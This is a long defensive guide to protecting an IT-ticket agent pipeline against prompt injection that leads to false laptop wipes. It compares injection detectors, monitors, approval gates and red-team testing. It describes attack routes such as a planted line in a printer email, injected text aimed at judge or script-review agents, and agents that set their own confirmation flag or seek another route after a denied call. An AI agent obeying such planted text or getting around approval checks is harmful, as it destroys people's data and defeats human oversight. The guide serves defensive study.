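ServiceNow's detector monitors every request to a language model and every response. According to *Now Assist Guardian* (2026), it logs suspected injections by default and lets the agents continue, blocking them only if an administrator turns blocking on. ServiceNow advises customers to study the logs for a time before enabling blocking, and warns that the detector can miss attempts. It now sells the detector as AI Guardian. According to *Use AI Guardian features in AI Admin Center* (2026), injection detection applies to all of ServiceNow's generative AI features. According to *Enable Guardian for External Agents* (2026), it is also on by default for agents from other vendors.

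ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* names the two models the detector uses, Virtue AI's VirtueGuard-Text-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but gives no catch rate or false positive rate for either. To learn these rates, a customer has to measure them on its own tickets.

The map of paths that planted text can take should also include the detector's settings. ServiceNow's *Guardian settings modifier AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that changes AI Guardian's settings when asked in ordinary language. Using it requires an administrator role, and by default other vendors' agents can't use it. But AppOmni's attack worked because the agents ran with an administrator's rights, and a similar attack might reach the detector's settings. The laptop company should keep this agent out of any team with an agent that reads tickets.

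### Tool results and messages between agents

Planted text can also enter after intake, through a laptop's name or a supplier's web page, so a builder can check every tool result before the agent receives it and every message between agents.

Some products combine this check with spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Spotlighting itself does not flag attacks. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes a simple version that puts special symbols before and after the text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Another version, datamarking, inserts a special token throughout the text.

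Microsoft announced spotlighting for Prompt Shields at its 2025 Build conference. The feature uses base-64 encoding, which rewrites any data in a set of 64 ordinary characters, and Microsoft configures the model to trust the encoded text less than the user's prompt. Spotlighting is off by default and makes prompts longer.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared spotlighting and a classifier with two defences of their own. Their Sanitizer is a language model that receives the user's request and a tool's result, and rewrites the result without any suspected instructions. Their Minimizer removes unnecessary information from a tool call before the tool receives it. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o, in percent.

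| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Spotlighting | 71.7 | 55.6 | 41.7 |
| Injection classifier | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Minimizer | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0.0 |

The classifier stopped most attacks, but it also halved the number of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking. On τ-bench, a test of long customer-service conversations with added data-theft attacks, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 51.7 to 6.9 percent. A classifier checks many harmless results during a long task, and wrongly flagging one may be enough to ruin the task. Spotlighting reduced successful attacks only moderately. The study describes it as delimiting text with special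 characters, so the results don't cover Microsoft's base-64 version.

The Sanitizer also did well on the other test sets. On τ-bench, it reduced the attack success rate from 56.1 percent to zero without reducing task completion. On InjecAgent, which simulates tool results that contain attacks, the rate fell from 8.3 to 0.3 percent. On Agent Security Bench, it fell from 68.8 to 16.3 percent, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to harmless tools that the benchmark counts as attacks.

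The researchers report that the Sanitizer caught 99.53 percent of attacks and had no false positives. However, when they examined nine tasks that failed more often with the Sanitizer, they found that it had removed necessary content in two. They blamed the agent for the other seven.

Attackers who adapt to a known detector succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest. Stronger adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against the Sanitizer on AgentDojo's Slack tasks from zero to 30 percent.

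The Sanitizer writes out each result in full, so its delay grows with the length of the text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues needed 3,348 seconds to run the attacks on the banking and Slack tasks with their defence, compared with 8,417 seconds for CaMeL. They don't report the delay per result in the main comparison, so a builder would have to time the Sanitizer on inventory records and web pages of realistic length.

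Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest, and the Sanitizer uses it to decide which text belongs in a result. That assumption doesn't hold for a ticket pipeline like the laptop company's, where the request is the ticket and may contain the planted line. The company should therefore give the Sanitizer a task description it has written for that category of ticket, such as "repair a printer", instead of the employee's or outsider's own words.

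The study also doesn't test messages between agents. These are harder to inspect because a routing agent may rephrase a planted instruction as an ordinary subtask, as GPT-4.1-mini did in Naik and colleagues' experiments. A classifier that looks for suspicious wording would miss the rephrased instruction, but checking the message against the ticket's category can still expose a subtask that doesn't belong.

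### Each proposed tool call

A check on a proposed call only has to detect that the action doesn't fit the request, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack in the text. AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, uses a separate language model for this. After each step, the model receives the user's goal, a record of the agent's earlier steps and the action the agent has chosen, and assesses whether the action serves the goal.

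Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios, half of them malicious, in which agents used simulated smartphone apps. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it caught more than 83 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.5 percent. Smaller models were much less useful because they flagged too many harmless actions.

On recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate from 17.6 to 2.9 percent, and adding PromptGuard 2 reduced it to 1.75 percent. The share of completed tasks fell from 47.7 to 43.1 percent with AlignmentCheck alone. Chennabasappa and colleagues scanned these runs afterwards and counted an attack as defended if an alarm occurred at any point. An alarm can't prevent a wipe that has already happened, so the laptop company's tool server would have to wait for the verdict before sending the command. In an example from the paper,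 the two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, a delay that doesn't matter when wiping a stolen laptop.

Under AlignmentCheck's standard instructions, the judge should clear an action when in doubt, or when the action is related to the goal but doesn't directly serve it, which reduces false alarms. A builder might prefer the opposite rule for device wipes, because wiping the wrong laptop after a real theft would count as a related action.

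Planted text can also target the judge. Chennabasappa and colleagues reduce this risk by withholding tool results from the judge and scanning its input with PromptGuard. But in a ticket pipeline, planted text can also reach the judge through the user's goal. If the builder supplies the whole printer email as the goal, the planted request to wipe the finance director's laptop becomes part of that goal, and the judge may approve it. The goal should therefore contain only the ticket's category and typed fields. Planted text might still cause the wrong category to be chosen, for example by making a printer fault look like a theft, but the tool server's check against the registered owner would still apply.

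The Minimizer also intervenes between the agent and the tool. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it mainly helped when the attacker wanted private data that the task didn't require. It offers little protection against a false wipe, because the only important information in the call is the device identifier, which the tool needs.

### The whole run

Some attacks consist of steps that each look acceptable. To find these attacks, a detector needs a record of every agent, message and call in the run. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) organises this record as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and the messages and calls between them as edges. One version contains every connection the system permits, and another contains those a particular run used.

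SentinelAgent examines the graph at three levels. For a node, it checks whether an agent acted within its role or a tool returned the kind of output it should. For an edge, it checks the message for planted instructions. For a path, it compares the sequence of steps with a library of known attack routes. He and colleagues use IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 model for the nodes and LlamaFirewall, which Meta had released within the previous month, for the edges.

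To build the library, a language model proposes normal and abnormal behaviour for each agent from its role, its tools and the system's layout, and security experts correct its proposals. He et al. considered treating every unexpected path as an attack instead, but expected too many false alarms. When a run matches a suspicious path, SentinelAgent repeats the checks on its nodes and edges with a lower alarm threshold. If these checks find nothing, it passes the case to a person.

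He et al. tested SentinelAgent on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. In the email assistant, a malicious email caused one agent to send false information in the user's name, and a second attack extracted private details from the user's calendar. In Magentic-One, a request for a summary concealed code that stole data. SentinelAgent detected the attacks and traced them through the agents. However, the researchers constructed the email assistant's traces themselves and report no catch rate or false positive rate, so the cases illustrate the method but don't measure its accuracy.

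For the laptop company, a path from a printer ticket to the wipe tool would be a clear anomaly. A line planted in a theft ticket would not stand out, because genuine theft tickets also lead to the wipe tool. He and colleagues had the same problem with their email assistant, where attacks shared part of their path with legitimate work, so they used the contents of the nodes and edges to tell the two apart.

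*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a separate paper with a similar title, suggests running fast rules first, then slower analysis by a language model. It notes that bursts of activity or repeated probing for personal information can be seen only across several messages. To connect requests that an attacker spreads over a week, a detector also has to link separate runs that affect the same account.

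ServiceNow has built some of this into a product. Its *Security & privacy tab in AI Control Tower* (2025) describes a map of agents, workflows and tools, and a chart of agents that may have strayed from their intended objective. An AI model produces the chart's data from the agents' execution history, and ServiceNow warns that it may miss cases. The product also counts successful and failed access to MCP servers, but only for traffic through ServiceNow's gateway. If the laptop company's device agent connects directly to its tool server, the counts will not include any of the agent's wipes.

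Analysing a whole run need not delay it. SentinelAgent collects events through queues that don't make the agents wait, and obtains the traces almost in real time. But the laptop may receive the wipe command before the analysis finishes. For the analysis to prevent the wipe, the tool server has to wait for it, and the SentinelAgent paper doesn't report how long that wait would be.

### The platform's own log

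The last place for a detector is the device-management platform, which records every command, whether or not it came through the agents. Jamf's *Protecting Your MDM Management Plane* explains that Jamf Pro logs every wipe with the account that ordered it, the time and the device. A customer can send these logs to a SIEM, a system that collects logs from across a company and raises alarms. Jamf lists bulk wipes that nobody flags in real time among the main risks to such platforms. In Jamf's console, users can wipe only one device at a time, but like Intune's limit on bulk actions, this doesn't stop a program from wiping many devices.

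A volume alarm counts wipes and fires when the count exceeds a limit. If the laptop company loses 1.5 laptops a week on average, it can expect 0.3 legitimate wipes per working day. If the losses are independent, three or more fall on the same day about once in 280 working days, so an alarm on the third wipe of a day would produce roughly one false alarm a year. An attacker who wipes two laptops a day would trigger it only on days that also had a legitimate wipe, about one working day in four, so the company also needs a weekly count.

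Software can find more in the log by comparing it with the tool server's own record. Every wipe that Intune or Jamf Pro lists should match one that the tool server sent. An unmatched wipe means that an administrator has used the console or that someone has the platform's credential and is bypassing the pipeline. The company can quickly rule out the first by asking its administrators. Detectors on tickets, messages or calls would miss the second, because no agent is involved.

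Monitoring the log doesn't delay any ticket, but the alarm comes after the platform has accepted the command, so it can prevent later wrong wipes but seldom the first. The agents must not have permission to change the log or the alarm's threshold.

### The printer email at all five positions

The table shows how detectors at each point in the pipeline would handle the printer email and the theft report that someone files with a bought password. The outcomes are predictions from how each kind of detector works, not test results.

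| Position | Printer email with a planted line | False theft report from a stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming ticket | Probably passes, because the line contains no explicit jailbreak | Passes |
| Tool results and messages | May raise an alarm if the detector knows the task is a printer repair | Passes |
| Proposed tool call | Likely alarm, because a wipe doesn't fit a printer repair | Passes, because a wipe fits a theft |
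| Whole run | Likely alarm, possibly after the wipe | Passes, because the path is normal |
| Platform's log | Passes as a single wipe | Passes as a single wipe |

The printer email resembles the only wording that worked in Lazer and colleagues' first experiments, which presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the job. A jailbreak classifier isn't designed to catch it. The check on the proposed call has the best chance of catching it in time to prevent damage, so a company that can run only one detector should put it there and make the tool server wait for the result before executing the call.

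Only the checks on the requester can expose the false theft report.

### Forty-eight alarms a day

Suppose the company receives 2,000 tickets a day, 2 of them malicious, and runs one detector on each ticket. Assume the detector catches 80 percent of malicious tickets and wrongly flags 2.3 percent of benign ones, which is close to AlignmentCheck's false positive rate of 2.5 percent.

true alarms = 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 a day

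false alarms = 1,998 × 0.023 ≈ 46 a day

Only about one alarm in 30 is real, because harmless tickets outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. The detector also misses a malicious ticket every two or three days. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08 percent, or one harmless ticket in 1,250. If the company received two malicious tickets a month instead of two a day, the detector would raise about 920 false alarms and 1.6 true ones in a month of 20 working days.

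More checks make this worse. A run might include one check on the ticket, nine on tool results and messages, and five on proposed calls. If each of these 15 checks has a false positive rate of 2.3 percent and they err independently, the share of clean runs with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁵ ≈ 0.295

That is about 30 percent, or nearly 590 runs a day. The real share would probably be lower, since several checks receive the same text and may make the same mistakes, but it can't fall below the 2.3 percent of a single check. If the checks were independent, each could raise a false alarm only about once in 645 uses to keep the rate for the whole run at 2.3 percent. Delay is a smaller problem. Using Chennabasappa and colleagues' timings, the 15 checks would add roughly 5 to 8 seconds to a run.

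Blocking every flagged ticket would turn away 46 honest requests a day with one check and nearly 600 with 15. The company can avoid most of this by letting an alarm restrict a run without ending it. A flagged run could still look up records and send a standard acknowledgement, but the tool server would hold any wipe it proposed. The company orders only 1.5 honest wipes a week, so even if 30 percent of clean runs raised an alarm, the server would wrongly hold a wipe about once every two weeks. With a single check that flags 2.3 percent of clean runs, that falls to about once every 29 weeks. Free-text replies need the same restriction as wipes, because the attackers in AppOmni's and Cato's demonstrations collected stolen data from tickets.

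Staff can review every alarm from one check but not from 15. At five minutes per alarm, the 48 daily alarms from one check take four hours to review, and the 590 from 15 checks take about 49 hours. A reviewer who has just dismissed 29 false alarms will also probably expect the next one to be false. If the company followed ServiceNow's advice to log first, it would at least learn its own false positive rate before anyone's work depends on it.

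Combining two detectors can either catch more attacks or reduce false alarms. The table assumes that both detectors have the same rates as before and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Malicious tickets caught a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1.6 | 46 |
| Alarm if either detector flags the run | 1.9 | 91 |
| Alarm only if both flag it | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Requiring both detectors to flag a request makes slightly more than half of the alarms real, but misses 36 percent of the attacks. The company could hold a wipe when either detector flags it, since a hold causes little disruption, and wake someone at night only when both do.

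The gain from combining detectors depends on how different they are. Two text classifiers trained on similar examples will often flag the same harmless tickets. A classifier combines better with a different type of evidence, such as a record that an outsider wrote part of the text, or a proposed tool call on a laptop that doesn't belong to the requester.

### After an alarm

At a press briefing in April 2026, ServiceNow demonstrated a workflow that responds to a suspected prompt injection, TechTarget reports. It showed an administrator which systems the attack could affect, then disabled the agent and its tools. The workflow can run with or without human approval. If no approval were required, the laptop company's 46 false alarms a day would disable the agent about every half hour. Every alarm should therefore hold the run automatically, but a person should decide whether to go further unless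 the evidence is strong, such as an unmatched wipe in the platform's log.

The tool server holds a run by rejecting further calls from it and suspending any wipe still in its waiting period. The software should preserve the run, including everything each agent received, because a restart could destroy that data.

If the alarm looks real, the next step is to revoke one of the two credentials that matter in the pipeline. Revoking the device agent's access to the tool server stops the agent and leaves the Intune credential available for staff in an emergency. If the log contains wipes that the tool server never sent, someone else may have a copy of the Intune credential, so the company has to revoke that one instead. An access token that the attacker already has may work until it expires, so staff should keep monitoring the log after the change. They also have to handle stolen laptops by hand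 until the pipeline is running again.

Investigators then trace the text to its source by working backwards from the flagged call. They compare the call with the message the device agent received, that message with the routing agent's input, and that input with the ticket and its attachments. SentinelAgent's reports are meant to identify where the attack entered and which agents passed it on. If the ticket contains nothing suspicious, the source may be a web page, a laptop's name or a tool's description. Alarms on several unrelated tickets that used the same tool suggest that the source is the tool's description.

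The last step is to search for other runs that read the same text. The search has to include runs without an alarm, because a detector that catches 80 percent of attacks misses one in five. It should look for the same sender, attachment, web page or tool version as well as the exact words, since an attacker may have reworded the instruction. This requires records of what agents do, which data they access and when, such as the activity logs described in ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026).

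Any comment, note or stored memory that an affected run wrote may contain the instruction too. Investigators therefore have to search for runs that read those texts, and repeat the search until it finds nothing new. They should remove or quarantine every copy before they restore the agent's credentials, or the next run that reads one could restart the attack.

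## Deciding which device actions a second person must approve

A detector's alarm can pause a wipe, but a person still has to decide whether the wipe goes ahead. An approval gate requires that decision every time, even without an alarm, so it is practical for only a few actions. If the laptop company required approval for each of its 2,000 daily tickets, staff would have to make 10,000 decisions in a five-day week, and only one or two would concern a legitimate wipe.

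### Rating an action

The company can decide which actions need a second person's approval by considering whether anyone can undo the action, how many devices one call can reach, and how soon the action takes effect compared with the time staff would need to notice a mistake and stop it.

A second person must approve any action that nobody can undo, even if it affects only one laptop, and any reversible action that could reach many laptops in a single call before anybody could intervene. For everything else, the tool server's checks on the requester and the device are enough.

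| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Devices reached | When it takes effect | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inventory | Nothing changes | Up to 5,000 | At once | None |
| Lock one Mac | Yes, with the passcode | 1 | When the Mac is online | None |
| Change a settings policy for a department | Usually, by restoring the old policy | Hundreds | As laptops check in | One administrator |
| Wipe one laptop | No | 1 | When the laptop is online | One administrator |
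| Run a script on a group of laptops | Depends on the script | The whole group | As laptops check in | One administrator, who reads the script |
| Wipe the whole fleet | No | 5,000, through repeated calls | As laptops check in | Closed to agents; two administrators |

Each tool has to be rated by the worst it can do. Intune can run scripts with full rights over the machine, so although most scripts are harmless, one can destroy data as thoroughly as a wipe. A lock can be undone only if somebody keeps the passcode. Jamf requires a six-character passcode with each lock command, so the tool server should generate and store it rather than leave that to the model.

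A fleet-wide wipe is hard to rate call by call because it can consist of 5,000 requests that each affect one laptop. The tool server's cap on devices addresses this problem. A builder can also lower an action's rating by changing how it runs. For example, if a new settings policy goes to ten laptops a day before the rest, staff have time to catch an error.

### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers with administrator access to Stryker's Microsoft systems used Intune's wipe function on the company's devices. Nobody has reported that an AI agent was involved, but the attack matters for agent pipelines because it shows how much harm valid commands can do. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026) reports no evidence of malware, so a malware scanner would have had nothing to find.

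The number of wiped devices is uncertain. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that tens of thousands were wiped. The security vendor SlashID cites a source in public reporting who put the number at nearly 80,000. Handala, the Iranian-linked group that claimed responsibility, said it had wiped more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems. Stryker employs over 53,000 people, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), so 80,000 would be about 1.5 devices per employee and 200,000 nearly four. The 80,000 figure is easier to believe, but neither is an official count.

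Stryker said its medical devices were unaffected. Its electronic ordering system went offline, however, and customers had to order through sales representatives.

A week later, on 18 March, CISA (2026) urged organisations to protect their device-management platforms by giving each administrative role only the permissions it needs, limiting which users and devices it can affect, and requiring phishing-resistant MFA. It also urged them to require a second administrative account to approve sensitive actions, such as wipes, scripts and role changes. CISA based the advice on Microsoft's guidance for Intune but recommends the same principles for other platforms.

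### Intune's Multi Admin Approval

Intune offers the third measure as Multi Admin Approval. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, a company turns it on separately for each type of resource by creating an access policy and naming a group of approvers. The policies can cover app deployments, compliance and configuration policies, scripts for Windows devices, roles, device categories and the access policies themselves. The device actions they cover are wiping, retiring and deleting. If the company wants a second person to approve other actions, such as a restart, it needs to add an approval step in the tool server.

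When an administrator orders a wipe in the console, approval works as follows.

1. The administrator submits the wipe with a business justification.
2. Intune holds the request. It sends no notification, so the administrator has to alert an approver about anything urgent.
3. An approver reads the request and accepts or rejects it. No administrator can approve their own request, even one with the highest role.
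4. After approval, the first administrator returns to the request and selects "Complete". Only then does Intune start the wipe.

A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. That limit suits a policy change better than a stolen laptop. If an employee reports a theft on Friday evening and no approver opens the queue until Tuesday, the request will have expired and the laptop will still contain its data. The company therefore needs its own alert for pending requests and a rota of approvers.

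CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* lists delay as one drawback and warns that a badly chosen approver group can let unauthorised scripts or apps through. MAA also separates accounts rather than people, so an attacker who controls one account that can request wipes and another that can approve them can meet its requirements alone. Approvers therefore need strong sign-in protection as much as requesters do.

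A company should finish the role assignments that approval requires before it adds a policy protecting roles. Microsoft warns that such a policy can block those assignments.

### When a program makes the request

Until June 2026, Multi Admin Approval applied to people but not to programs that called Intune under their own credentials. Reinhard (2026), in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*, calls this a real gap because anyone who took over such a credential could bypass approval. The laptop company's tool server has this kind of credential.

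Intune now also holds these calls if the company has an access policy for the resource. According to Microsoft, the tool server first sends the wipe request with a justification in its header. Intune returns error 403, which George56 also received for a missing permission, but this response includes an approval code. After an administrator approves the request in Intune's admin center, the tool server resends the original request with the approval code. Applications can check the status of a request but can't approve one.

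In the console, one administrator proposes a wipe and another reviews it, but in the pipeline the application proposes it, so the approver may be the first person to consider the request. This is a good reason to keep fleet-wide actions out of the pipeline and have a human administrator submit them.

The justification also gives the approver a reason for the wipe, which an ordinary wipe request lacks. If the device agent writes the justification, planted text can influence the approver through the agent's wording. The tool server should instead build the justification from the ticket's structured fields.

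Ordinary code should handle error 403, too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies them permission. A device agent that interprets "approval required" as a failure might try to get the same result with a script. The company should therefore require a second person's approval for scripts as well as wipes, and the tool server should tell the agent only that the request is pending.

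Companies can also exempt trusted applications. An administrator adds the application to the access policy's exclusion list, and a second administrator has to approve the change. After that, the application's calls go through without approval, while people's actions on the same resource still need it. If a company excluded a tool server, every agent acting through that server could send the wipe command without a second person's approval.

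Organizations face considerable pressure to exclude applications from the approval requirement, because an unattended pipeline stops whenever it needs approval. Plentics, which sells software for managing Intune, explains in *Intune Multi Admin Approval* how to add its own product to the exclusion list. Reinhard thinks exclusion is often the more realistic option for pure automation, but he also calls every excluded application a bypass and advises keeping the list short.

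Since each policy covers one type of resource, the laptop company could exclude a patching tool from approval for apps and still require approval for device actions. It should not exclude the tool server from either policy. If the company needs Intune tasks to run unattended, it should register a separate application that can't wipe devices or run scripts.

### What Intune's own agents may do

Intune already includes agents that take part in these decisions, and Microsoft lists four. The Policy Configuration Agent recommends settings that an administrator can use to create a policy. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent ranks security weaknesses by risk. The Device Offboarding Agent needs an administrator's approval before it removes any device. *Admin tasks in Microsoft Intune* (LiMiller, 2026) lists the offboarding agent as in public preview in February 2026 and describes a single queue for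 its suggestions and for Multi Admin Approval requests.

The Change Review Agent, also in public preview, advises the approver to approve a request, reject it or get more information. According to Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent*, it covers only requests that involve PowerShell scripts on Windows devices, so it doesn't assess wipes. An administrator starts it manually and makes the final decision.

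The agent evaluates a script that the requester wrote, so an attacker could include text aimed at the reviewing model, such as a comment that the script has already been checked. This risk is inferred from how language models process text, not from tests of this agent. Microsoft lists prompt injection as a typical cause of one of the agent's error messages but doesn't report how often the agent would detect it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out the same weakness in a different system, where a model classifies tools from descriptions that their suppliers wrote, but did not test that system against injection.

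Until somebody publishes such a test, an approver should read every script regardless of the agent's recommendation, and use the recommendation only as a reason to look harder. A "reject" can save time, but an "approve" may be the result an attacker was trying to produce.

### A confirmation that the agent gives itself

According to its description, the community-built Jamf Pro server for MCP has destructive operations "require explicit confirmation" (*Jamf Pro MCP Server*). In the source code on Glama, that confirmation is a true-or-false field that the model fills in when it calls the tool.

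If the device agent tells the server to erase a Mac without setting the field, the server rejects the request and returns a message saying to set it to true. The model receives that message and can then set the field and retry without consulting anyone, so the field doesn't ensure that a person has approved the erasure. Some programs that run agents ask the user to approve every tool call, which would add a real check, but no user is watching the laptop company's pipeline at night.

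The rating also needs a separate column for how many devices a call can affect. In the code, lock and erase commands take one device each, whereas a script can go to a list of devices. The tool for creating policies can attach scripts and apply them to all computers, again with only the model's own confirmation. Version 2.1.0 of the server, from February 2026, has 108 tools, up from 56 (Glama), so a company that rated the earlier version would also have to rate the new tools.

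A builder can run this server in read-only mode, which blocks all changes. For locks and wipes, the builder would have to replace the field with a lookup in an approval system that the agents can't write to.

Jamf recommends that companies define their configuration in code and have a colleague review each change before it takes effect. This review covers policies and settings but not wipes, because a wipe is a command sent to one device and isn't part of the configuration. Jamf suggests that the account used to automate configuration changes have no permission to wipe devices.

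### Approval by habit

Even when a real person must approve an action, the check can fail because people get used to saying yes. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they examine some requests far more closely than others.

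Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a person who was used to approving prompts would have gained very little.

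Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check its default, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. An administrator deciding whether to approve an action on a colleague's laptop might take more care. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Yan's study supports the concern about people but is less favourable to automatic checks. Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually let through 40.3 percent of these unwanted actions. With an automatic reviewer, the figure was about 46 percent. A third group set general rules in advance and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet about 60 percent of the unwanted actions went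 through. Most of this group's rules required the agent to ask for approval, which participants then gave.

This result complicates the usual advice to use fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person can be less safe than asking rarely, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of routine actions is more likely to approve a malicious one. Anthropic's decline from 17 to 5 percent fits that argument. Yan's study shows that having fewer prompts is not enough, but it doesn't show that fewer prompts did any harm, because the three designs differed in several ways.

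Some people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files.

Attackers could deliberately exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. At the laptop company, wipes above the daily cap go to a person. If that person had to decide on each wipe separately, attackers could wear them down with a flood of false theft reports. A sudden excess should therefore pause all wipes until someone has investigated the whole batch.

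### What the approver needs to see

The content of the approval screen can make a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless on its own.

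The volunteers used one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact contents of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

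The last screen quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact call and stated in one sentence what the call would do, given the earlier steps. Reviewers could open the evidence behind that sentence. After adjustment, this screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but its advantage is uncertain because the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The study is exploratory because it had only 20 volunteers per screen and no analysis plan registered in advance.

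For the laptop company, the tool server should build the approval screen from the call it is about to send and from the company's records. The screen should leave out the agent's own summary, such as "wipe needed to complete the repair", because planted text may have produced it. Here is what an approver would see if the printer email and the false theft report from a stolen account both reached the gate.

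| Line on the screen | Printer email | False theft report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Wipe one laptop; nobody can undo it | Wipe one laptop; nobody can undo it | The pending call and the company's rating |
| Registered owner | Finance director | Employee 3068 | Inventory |
| Requester | Outside email address, no sign-in | Employee 3068, signed in | Sign-in system |
| Recent account changes | None | Phone number changed on Monday | Account log |
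| Owner's confirmation | None | No answer on the old number | Record of the call |
| Consequence | A request from outside would erase the finance director's laptop | An unconfirmed report would erase the laptop, shortly after a change of phone number | Fixed sentences, filled in from the lines above |

The screen gives the approver a reason to insist on a video call or a visit to the office, though it can't prove that the theft report is false. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable, so the first line does this.

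Each approval should also cover only the call shown to the approver. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the arguments the person reviewed and check again if those arguments change. Microsoft tells developers to resend the original request with the approval code, so they should test what happens if the resent request names a different laptop. Whatever the outcome, the tool server can keep a copy of the approved call and refuse to send anything else.

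Even the best screen in the study let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. If administrators missed unsafe requests at the same rate and each decision were independent, an attacker with five attempts would have about a 75 percent chance of getting at least one wipe approved. A rejected wipe should pause the run and trigger an investigation before the attacker can try again.

The company can also test its approvers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and monitoring whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. With 1.5 legitimate wipe requests a week, an approver could accept all 78 in a year and never have a reason to refuse. If the company planted one request a month to wipe an empty spare laptop, more than one request in eight would be false. Accepting a planted request would do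 no harm, and it would show the company that its approval step has stopped working.

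## Testing the whole pipeline and reading the results

A planted request to wipe a spare laptop tests the approver, but an attack usually has to get past several agents and the tool server first. To find out how far attacks get, the company has to attack the whole pipeline, and it can't do that on the 5,000 laptops its employees use.

### Building the test

The testers need a second tenant, a separate instance of Microsoft's cloud services with its own users, devices and credentials. They enrol about 20 spare laptops or virtual machines in it under fictional owners, and install the pipeline with the same models, standing instructions, tools and approval settings as in production. Before the first attack, they try to read the production inventory with the test credential and stop if the read succeeds.

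Next, they define harm as events that software can observe, because a description like "the agent behaved suspiciously" leaves room for argument. One such event is Intune accepting a wipe command for a laptop that nobody had reported stolen. Others might be a restricted ticket's text appearing where the attacker can read it, an account gaining an administrator role, or a script reaching a group of laptops.

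The testers keep three records of each run.

| Record | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted calls | Tool server's log, including refused calls | Whether the attack influenced the agents |
| Executed calls | Intune's log of accepted commands | Whether the checks and approval gates held |
| Effects | Test laptops, ticket system, mailboxes | Whether the harm occurred |

Suppose that in 200 attacks, the agents attempt 30 wipes, the tool server accepts two, and only one laptop is wiped because the other is offline. Counting only wiped laptops gives an attack success rate of 0.5 percent. That figure doesn't show that the agents attempted a wipe in 15 percent of runs and that the tool server stopped nearly all of those attempts. If someone later loosened the ownership check, most of those 30 wipes might go through. If an effect occurs without an attempted call, the attack bypassed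 the tool server.

The testers then plant text at every entry point on the company's map, including emails, portal tickets, laptop names, supplier pages and tool descriptions. They need to try several wordings at each point and run each wording several times, since a model can respond differently to the same text. They should also run every ticket without the planted text, to distinguish the effects of an attack from the agents' ordinary mistakes.

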